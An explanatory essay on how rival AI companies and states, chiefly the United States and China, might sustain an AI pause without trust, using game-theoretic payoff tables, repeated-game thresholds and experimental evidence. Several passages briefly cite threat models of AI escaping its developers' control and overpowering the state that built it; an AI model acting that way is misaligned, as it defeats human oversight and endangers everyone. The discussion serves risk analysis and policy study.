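# How rival AI developers and states can cooperate without trusting each other

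## What does it mean to cooperate with a rival you do not trust?

Rivals sometimes keep an agreement even though neither trusts the other. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have long studied how they do this, mostly in war, treaties and trade, and researchers are now asking the same question about artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two states can each build an AI system powerful enough to give its owner a lasting lead, but dangerous enough that its builders might lose control of it. Each government would prefer that neither rush. But each suspects that the other would promise to go slowly and then keep working at full speed in a secret data centre. If both act on that suspicion, both will rush, which both consider worse than if neither had.

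Heads of AI companies have described the same bind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 about whether he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his rivals would stop as well. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins its analysis of AI competition with this exchange.

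As of late 2026, the main rival states are the United States and China. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a "trust deficit" between them, in which Washington sees Chinese AI development as a strategic challenge and Beijing sees American rules and technology alliances as an attempt at containment. The leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, compete with one another and with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Their statements show that they want a slower pace, but not that they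 believe their competitors would keep to one.

### Cooperation, trust and reliance on incentives

Rivals cooperate when each adjusts what it does, at some sacrifice or risk to itself, so that both come out better than if each had gone its own way. This does not require goodwill. Oye (1985) sets two conditions for cooperation to be an issue in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on how states deal with each other with no government above them. First, both sides must prefer mutual restraint to a race. If even one does not, they are in what Oye calls deadlock and have nothing to agree on. Second, each side must prefer cheating a cooperative rival to being cheated. Otherwise restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a bargain. Oye advises suspecting deadlock first when a conflict appears. A government convinced that winning the AI race is worth any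 risk would be in deadlock with its rival, however well a treaty was designed.

One reason to expect a rival to keep an agreement is trust. In the strict sense, trust is a belief that the rival's motives or character will lead it to keep the agreement, held firmly enough to act on without protection. Another reason is incentives, when breaking the agreement would leave the rival worse off. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party would be worse off breaking it, without needing an outside authority to make that so.

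The political theorist Russell Hardin defined trust differently, as "encapsulated interest". In his account, one person trusts another when she thinks he values their continuing relationship and therefore has his own reasons to take her interests into account. The research project InterPARES Trust quotes Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002): "You encapsulate my interests in your own interests." So for Hardin, self-interested reliability counts as trust if it comes from wanting the relationship to last.

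Many philosophers find this too generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes an employer who treats his staff well only because he wants to keep them around, for a private reason they would find repugnant. He is reliable, but his staff would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew the reason. The entry also discusses Annette Baier's test for separating trust from reliance: a person whose trust is misplaced is betrayed, not just disappointed as she would be when an alarm clock fails. Past some point, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it can be said to trust that party. A government that accepts an AI pause only with inspectors in its rival's data centres is relying on the inspectors rather than trusting its rival.

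Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that a society can work well when its members do not trust one another, because other mechanisms support cooperation. In a small community, people keep their agreements because they fear for their reputations. Business partners can trade without trust because courts enforce contracts. An employer who monitors an employee can hand over great responsibility without much faith in the person. Cook, Hardin and Levi add that distrust can even help, since it moves people to build protections. Their example is the founders of the United States, whose suspicion of government led them to create checks and balances.

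Most of these mechanisms ultimately rely on a court or a boss, which limits how far they apply to rival powers. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later volume from the same research programme, describes a closer parallel in the Maghrebi traders of the Middle Ages. These merchants did business with one another over long distances under rules they developed themselves. The trade was profitable enough to be worth protecting, and a cheat stood to lose friends and status as well as income. But the traders also shared a written language and a community that could expel cheats. Washington and Beijing have no such community, so the terms of any bargain between them would themselves have to deter cheating.

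### Is reliance on incentives only a thinner kind of trust?

Anyone who counts on a rival's interests must still believe that the rival understands those interests, will act on them, and has leaders who control their agencies and companies well enough to carry out their decisions. Some philosophers would call that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "risk-assessment" views, which hold that people trust someone whenever they rely on them because the risk looks low, whatever that person's motive. According to E-International Relations, the international relations scholar Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side is willing to reciprocate cooperation, and holds that cooperation requires some trust.

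The objection is about more than wording. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, defines trust only as a firm's belief that its rival is rational. It models two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stopped too, but each fears that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the belief in the rival's rationality is weak, both firms race in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone), and disaster is certain. If the belief is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both possible. The chance of an endless race between two rational firms falls towards zero only when the belief is strong. So even a bargain with good incentives can fail if each party doubts that the other responds to incentives.

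Larson (1997) argued in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* that verification cannot replace a minimum of trust in the other side's good faith. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) take up this point in *From Trust Deficits to Pervasive Mistrust* and apply Hardin's account to states. They argue that an interest in keeping a relationship going does not by itself produce trust, or every long-standing relationship between states would be a trusting one. Governments may cheat on purpose, and even honest ones may later reassess their interests.

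That last point is probably the most serious for AI, because a technical advance could, within months, change what a government stands to gain by cheating. Governments can still rely on incentives, but only if those incentives last as long as the bargain does. A government can still do more about what its rival would gain by cheating, and how soon anyone would notice, than about its rival's character, which is hard even to observe.

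### The four payoffs

Game theorists describe this kind of situation by listing what each side gets from each combination of choices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause between two countries, gives illustrative values. Each state either holds back or advances. Each cell below lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
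| **A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

T is the payoff from a breakout, a secret or sudden advance while the rival is still holding back. C is the payoff from both sides holding back, R from both racing, and S from holding back while the rival advances.

Gan's payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each state and sole control of the technology is worth 4 more. If both states advance or both pause, each expects half the value of control, which is 2. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe reduces the value of survival and control to zero, but these deductions still apply. Catastrophe becomes more likely as more states advance.

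| Payoff | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (breakout) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C (mutual restraint) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R (race) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S (holding back alone) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. But the basic argument requires only that T is highest, followed by C, R and then S.

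That order makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If state B holds back, state A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. A therefore does better by advancing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when they would have got 2.5 each if both had held back. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

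Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still gain 0.7 by advancing, so trust alone would not lead them to cooperate. For the parties to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once, something has to change the payoffs.

Cooperation is easier in an assurance game, which is usually illustrated by a stag hunt, an example that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave does better to chase a rabbit too. Similarly, each rival prefers restraint if the other will also hold back, but prefers to race if it will not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence has this form, and calls it a "trust dilemma".

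Changing one of Gan's assumptions turns one game into the other. Suppose a lone breakout is as dangerous as a race by both, with a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. T then falls from 3.2 to 2.2 and S from 0.6 to 0.4, while C stays at 2.5 and R at 1.0. If B holds back, state A now does better by holding back too, because the added risk of catastrophe outweighs the gain from racing alone. A's choice therefore depends on how confident it is in B. With these numbers, the break-even point is a two-in-three chance that B will hold back, at which both of A's options are worth 1.8 on average. Below that, A should race, even though it would prefer that both hold back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a similar "trust threshold" for companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, and note that a company can help a competitor reach it by sharing information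 about itself.

Which game the rivals are playing therefore depends largely on how dangerous a lone winner's system would be. Two governments can also disagree about that danger, so one may be playing a prisoner's dilemma while the other plays an assurance game.

### Four conditions and three routes

Four conditions are supposed to make restraint pay for rivals who do not trust each other:

1. The parties expect to go on dealing with each other for a long time, so that cheating now costs them the gains of later cooperation.
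2. Limits on aggressive capabilities reduce what a breakout can win and what its victim can lose.
3. The parties are clear about what they have agreed, so that each can tell compliance from cheating and respond to the right one.
4. The risks start small and grow, so that no single betrayal is worth much.

All four appear in Oye's 1985 essay. It discusses the "shadow of the future" (the effect of expected future dealings on present choices), buying defensive instead of offensive weapons, writing down norms to remove ambiguity, and splitting large deals into smaller steps, a tactic Oye credits to Thomas Schelling and Robert Axelrod. Oye's own headings are payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. The list above omits the number of players, which matters because retaliation among many parties can hit everyone, not just the cheat, and cooperation may then break down. This is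 a greater worry for a field of competing companies than for two governments.

These conditions belong to one route to cooperation, changing the incentives. A second route is to build trust, so that each side comes to think better of the other's motives. Larson recommends step-by-step agreements in which each side tests the other's good faith at limited risk, or unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy. Small steps therefore serve both routes, because a government can learn about its rival from them, and because they can limit its losses even if it learns nothing. The third route is enforcement, where an outside authority punishes whoever breaks the agreement. This could in principle work among American AI companies, since one government can bind them all, but not between the United States and China, since neither recognises a higher authority.

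Askell and colleagues point out that trust and incentives to cooperate can strengthen each other. Xiao writes that Western security thinking tends to treat trust as something that rules and transparency gradually produce, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for any cooperation. Xiao nevertheless regards "strategic mutual trust" on AI as unrealistic for now and proposes narrower cooperation, such as exchanging information about AI failures and accidents or keeping channels open in a crisis. Its purpose would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". Such cooperation requires little of either side and would leave both free to keep racing.

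## Do competing AI developers and states gain from holding back together?

Most researchers who model the AI race agree that both sides would be better off if both held back than if both raced. They disagree about what a state would do if it were sure that its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would race anyway, so an agreement has to make cheating worse for each side than complying. In an assurance game, it would hold back too, so an agreement mainly has to give each side enough confidence that the other will hold back.

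### The case for racing

The usual argument for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out before arguing against it. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The argument has four premises:

- Developers could build AGI soon.
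- Whoever controls AGI alone gains a decisive advantage.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing, or soon will.

A state that accepts all four premises has a reason to race whatever its rival does, because racing wins the advantage if the rival holds back and avoids submission if the rival races. Supporters of racing often admit that AGI could be dangerous, but reply that slowing down would not help much. Safety researchers need advanced systems to study and could use them as assistants, so slowing down would also slow their research.

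Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma without arguing for it. This makes Gan's test of an agreement demanding, since trust alone could not sustain an agreement in such a dilemma.

### The case that racing endangers the racer

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, assumes, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also shares their assumption that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if all this is true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

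One danger of racing is war, because a decisive advantage over a nuclear power must include the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent. That power would see the AI project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. A racing state could escape this danger only if its rival did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win. But there is no reason to race a rival that does not understand the stakes, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be very close behind, which leaves no time for caution.

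The developers could also lose control of the system. An AI that can overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it. A sudden military lead would probably require AI capabilities to grow extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control them. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that American democracy would survive if the United States won the race.

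They illustrate the result with an example in which a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The state should then hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect. But the low threshold comes mostly from the large gap between 10 and 2, and they do not estimate the real gap.

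They also describe a case in which a rational state races despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. To change its choice, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

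Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach an assurance game by revising the payoffs in three steps. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| Step in the argument | Racing alone (T) | Mutual restraint (C) | Race by both (R) | Holding back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
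| Count the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

For the first revision, they list five kinds of catastrophe: AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on making AI follow its users' intentions addresses only the first. Racing also makes much safety research less useful, because a test showing that a system is dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop.

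The second revision is based on doubts about how much the winner would gain. A small lead might not be enough to dominate, and rivals could prevent a large one by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres.

The final revision matters most because it breaks the tie between racing alone and mutual restraint in favor of restraint. It is also the weakest, because it counts the benefits of successful cooperation, and whether cooperation can succeed is in dispute. Several of the listed dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count only against a race by both sides would also threaten a state that raced alone. Counting them against racing alone too would be a simpler way to reach the same result.

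Both papers also focus mainly on a decisive advantage, which may not exist. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A large lead that fell short of domination could still be worth having, and would be less likely to provoke a war. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also points out that AI competition may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finish line. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore fit this ongoing competition better, even if the assurance game fits a final race to superintelligence.

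### How one number can change the game

Gan's formula shows how dangerous racing alone must be before the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of real risks. If p1 is the chance of catastrophe when one state races alone, that state's payoff is T = (1 − p1)(1 + 4) − 0.8, using Gan's values for survival (1), control (4) and the deduction for advancing (0.8).

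1. Multiplying out gives T = 4.2 − 5p1, so each extra percentage point of danger lowers T by 0.05.
2. Mutual restraint is worth C = 2.5, whatever p1 is.
3. T equals C when 5p1 = 1.7, which gives p1 = 0.34.

A state that is sure its rival will hold back still gains by breaking out if p1 is below 34%, but does better to hold back if p1 is higher. Gan assumes that a lone breakout is no more dangerous than a race by both, so p1 can rise only to 40%. It is at that limit in the case described earlier, with T at 2.2, S at 0.4 and R at 1.0.

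The two-in-three threshold in that case comes from comparing a state's two choices. Let q be the chance that its rival holds back.

1. Holding back is worth 2.5q + 0.4(1 − q) on average.
2. Advancing is worth 2.2q + 1.0(1 − q).
3. The two are equal when 0.3q = 0.6(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3, or about 67%.

| Chance of catastrophe when one state races alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
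|---|---|
| 20% (Gan's example) | No level is enough |
| 34% | 100% |
| 36% | 85% |
| 38% | 74% |
| 40% | 67% |

Whether trust can help at all therefore depends on a difference of a few percentage points in the danger, and nobody can measure the danger that precisely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

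Making a race by both more dangerous does not always help. With p1 back at 20%, holding back alone is worth 0.6. If the chance of catastrophe in a race by both rises above about 53%, racing is worth less than that, so a state whose rival breaks out does better to keep waiting. Its threat to answer a breakout is then no longer believable. Game theorists call this situation chicken, in which each side wants to advance if the other will yield but otherwise prefers to yield. Gan finds this problem in a scenario where a race carries an 80% risk. The leading country's threat to resume development becomes credible only after 6.1 months of a joint pause, once safety research has made a race more survivable.

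### Does the danger still matter once a race has begun?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even an enormous danger will not stop a race that is already under way. In a simplified version of the argument, AGI has a chance x of causing a catastrophe, whoever deploys it, and every state loses D if the catastrophe happens.

- A state that deploys first can expect (1 − x) times the prize, minus xD.
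- A state that waits while its rival deploys gets no prize, and still expects to lose xD.

The loss xD is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better however large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that smaller AI disasters would not stop the race either.

The argument holds only if the rival will deploy whatever happens and the risk is the same whoever goes first. If the presence of a second racer leads both to cut corners, holding back lowers the risk and the loss no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two states choose before the race begins. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from an AI that escapes control exceeds the advantage of being first. The results are compatible. An agreement is much easier to reach before each side assumes the other will race.

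Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no state is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In mid-2025, more than a year ago, they did not think a true race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved between countries.

How close the rivals are also matters. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

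- If both fear losing control enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear losing control less than they fear the other's victory, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- The frontrunner may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

A pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner gains less, or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. The last of the four situations, which has no equivalent in models with two identical states, suggests that the weaker side may be harder to persuade.

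### How information about rivals changes risk-taking

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented an early model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's rules. Each competitor has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The competitor with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

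A simple case with two firms shows the effect of information. Suppose the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, the winner takes everything, and each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If neither firm knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A firm that chose more safety would lose too many close races, and one that chose less would risk disaster for too few extra wins.

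Now suppose both firms know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. The weaker firm can overtake by setting its safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. It can do this whenever the leader's safety level is above 0.3, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. Since the average lead between two such firms is one third, the average chance of disaster is about 67%.

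Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also concluded that danger grows as competitors learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their model assumes that the competitor with the higher score always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). According to Gan, they examine how states' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects how much safety they choose, and how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. More information may therefore have different effects in different races.

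This is not necessarily a problem for agreements that depend on openness, because the information in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is about how far each competitor has got, not whether it is keeping a promise. A state could in principle show that it has stopped training larger models without revealing how good its existing ones are. In practice, it will be difficult to verify one without revealing the other, because inspectors who check for a breakout may also learn about capabilities.

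Two essays in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race to AGI is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because a state may misjudge its rival and start a war. A faster and more open race could therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. The two-firm example supports Brundage's worry, because it shows that openness about progress can add to the pressure, but it leaves out the risk of war through misjudgment.

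### Five ways to make restraint more attractive

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate. These are its belief about its competitor and the four payoffs. The last column below shows how the 67% threshold from the illustration changes if one payoff moves by 0.1 in the direction that favors cooperation.

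| Factor | What it changes | Confidence now needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises the belief that the rival will hold back | 67% (unchanged, but easier to reach) |
| Shared upside | Raises C, the value of mutual restraint | 60% |
| Low exposure | Raises S, the value of holding back alone | 62.5% |
| Low advantage | Lowers T, the value of a breakout | 60% |
| Shared downside | Lowers R, the value of a race by both | 62.5% |

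Markets and laws already affect these payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise C and S. Fines for neglecting safety lower T and R. Askell and colleagues think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, do not abandon safety testing. They think the pressures on AI companies are weaker, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people other than the customers.

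Companies' gains from holding back together are limited because a company can lose no more than it owns. It may therefore care too little about a disaster that would harm society far more. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, competing companies may prefer to race, even when the public would be better off if they didn't.

Askell and colleagues add that close competition makes cooperation harder, since a small betrayal can then decide who leads. Disagreement about the danger also makes it harder. A company that thinks its systems are harmless sees little risk in racing ahead, and more cautious companies will expect it to do so.

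### What players do in simulated races

No one can test these models on a real race to superintelligence, but researchers have watched people act one out in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players repeatedly made international agreements but often struggled to make them hold. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that states that fall behind would feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected their independence after the winner deployed its system.

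The games support the claim that a race can lead to war, and show that people in these roles look for agreements. They are weak evidence about the incentives real states face. The designers chose how quickly AI would advance and what it could do, and the published findings are the organizers' impressions, not the results of a controlled experiment. The players also risked nothing of their own. All the games took place before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026.

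### What if leaders deny the danger?

Leaders who see no serious danger, or who value winning above everything, may prefer a race to mutual restraint. The rivals would then have nothing to agree on, which Oye calls deadlock. American policy has given some grounds for this worry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. Roussel and colleagues report that in China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion.

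Gan's values can illustrate what deadlock would require. Suppose a leader thinks that a pause would leave control evenly shared, but that its own side would probably win a race.

- If the leader accepts that a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, even certain victory is worth only 2.2, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint.
- If the leader thinks that a race is no more dangerous than a pause, at 10%, it prefers to race once it puts its chance of winning above two thirds.
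- If the leader accepts the 40% risk and is certain of winning, it prefers to race only if it values control at more than six times survival.

With these numbers, a leader who denies the danger causes deadlock only if they also expect to win. The most worrying leader is one who believes AI companies about the power of superintelligence but not about its dangers.

Leaders' beliefs can change. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. But a poll of the public doesn't measure what presidents and generals think. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

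Better evidence may also come too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that nobody can settle how hard advanced AI will be to control before such systems exist. The heads of several leading AI companies have said they would welcome a slower pace, which suggests that they at least are not in deadlock. But they do not decide for Washington or Beijing, and the two governments cannot reach a bargain if either one prefers to race.

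## When does the prospect of future dealings deter cheating?

Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma would both race if they dealt with each other only once. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, each has to weigh what it would gain by cheating against what it would lose when its rival stops cooperating. Whether the loss is larger depends on the payoffs and on how likely the dealings are to continue.

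### The cheating threshold

Suppose two states choose once a year whether to hold back or advance. After each round there is a fixed chance, d, called the continuation probability, that another will follow. Both states use a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: hold back until the rival advances, then advance in every later round.

1. A state that always complies gets C in every round. Weighting each later round by the chance that it happens, the total is C + dC + d²C and so on, which equals C / (1 − d).
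2. A state that cheats gets T once and R in every round after that, or T + dR / (1 − d).
3. Complying is at least as good when C / (1 − d) ≥ T + dR / (1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR.
4. Rearranging gives d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R), the cheating threshold.

With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 0.7 / 2.2, or 0.32. If T rises to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to 7.5 / 9, or 0.83.

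| Continuation probability | Value of complying | Value of cheating if T = 3.2 | Value of cheating if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 11.0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 7.2 | 14.0 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |

At a continuation probability of 0.32, dealings last about one and a half rounds on average, so even the prospect of a few more rounds can deter a modest temptation to cheat. At 0.83, they last about six rounds. The 0.83 threshold assumes that a side that breaks out gains something it could not get through restraint or an open race. If T reached 10 only because control of the technology was worth more, C and R would also rise under Gan's formula, and the threshold would be 0.57.

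Racing permanently is a harsh punishment, and a milder one deters less. Suppose the victim races for one round and then returns to restraint. The cheat gains 0.7 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, if there is one, so the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.47. If T is 10, the cheat gains 7.5, and the victim would have to race for at least five rounds to cancel that out. The threat of a long punishment is also hard to believe, because both sides would be better off forgiving the cheating and starting again.

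### Axelrod's tournaments and the folk theorem

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won against 13 other entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. It won because it did well with other cooperative programs and lost little to the rest, although it never outscored its opponent in any match.

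The tournaments made the idea of cooperation without trust famous, but they tested it under conditions that favored cooperation. The chance of another round in the second tournament was over 99%, no program could eliminate another, and none ever misread a move. Tit for Tat's success also depended on which other programs entered.

The folk theorem is a more general result in game theory. If the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. With Gan's payoffs, each state can guarantee itself 1.0 per round by always advancing. Permanent restraint, worth 2.5 per round to each, is one equilibrium. Another is a lopsided deal in which both hold back for three rounds out of four and only state A advances in the fourth. A then averages about 2.7 and B about 2.0, and B may still prefer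 this to a race.

Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however long the future. If A expects B to advance in every round whatever A does, A does better to advance too, and the same is true for B. Gan adds monitoring strong enough to deter a cheat and finds that mutual racing is still an equilibrium. A long future therefore makes restraint possible, but the two governments will move from racing to restraint only if each expects the other to do the same.

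### What people do in the laboratory

Because the theory allows so many outcomes, economists have turned to experiments. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, and after each round a random draw, with odds they knew, decided whether there would be another. When a game ended, they started again with the same payoffs and odds, so they could learn from experience.

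The table below gives the share of players who cooperate in the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated these figures from the pooled data for one set of payoffs, with a cheating threshold of one third.

| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In experiments, experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of future dealings, and beginners hardly at all. Washington and Beijing will not get fifteen attempts at cooperating on AI, so the beginners' results may be the better guide to how they would behave, even though both governments have long experience of other negotiations and far more time to think than a participant in an experiment.

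A continuation probability above the cheating threshold is not enough to make most people cooperate. In the seventh game, 49% cooperated on average when it was above the threshold, and 14% when it was below. Even with a 90% chance of another round, cooperation ranged from 30% to 87% depending on the payoffs. One reason is that the threshold leaves out S, the payoff from holding back while the other side advances. A player who doubts that the partner will cooperate has to consider S, however attractive lasting cooperation would be.

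Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also examine a stricter test, called risk dominance. Cooperation is risk dominant if the grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow it or to always cheat. With Gan's payoffs, this requires a continuation probability of 0.42 instead of 0.32. In the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated when the payoffs and continuation probability met this test, and 16% when they did not. Even when they did, many players cheated in some of the experiments. Reducing what a state loses if its rival cheats should therefore help, even though S does not appear in the formula for the 0.32 threshold.

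If both players know which round is the last, both should cheat in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning leads all the way back to the first. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, and found that people cooperated significantly more when the end was random. When the end is known, cooperation tends to collapse near the end, though the theory implies that it should collapse at once. Results from other games are mixed. In one experiment on contributions to a common fund, people contributed no more when the ending was random, though their contributions fell less between the first round and the last.

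Proposals for an AI pause often have an end date. Gan describes Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Both countries would know the end date years in advance. But an AI breakout takes time, unlike a choice in a laboratory game. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, a lagging state that began cheating in roughly the last four months could not overtake the leader before the leader resumed work. The temptation to cheat may therefore be greatest some time before the pause ends.

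### A longer future can also delay agreement

The folk theorem implies that rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain many different agreements, and they will disagree about which is best. If the United States and China were negotiating a pause in AI development, Washington would presumably want to freeze its lead and Beijing to narrow it. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future makes this problem worse, because the longer an agreement will last, the more its terms matter and the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones.

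In Fearon's model, two states first choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, and neither benefits from cooperating until one gives way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If both deals are enforceable, a state that outlasts the other gains the extra value of the deal it prefers in every future year. States that care more about the future value this gain more and mind the delay less.

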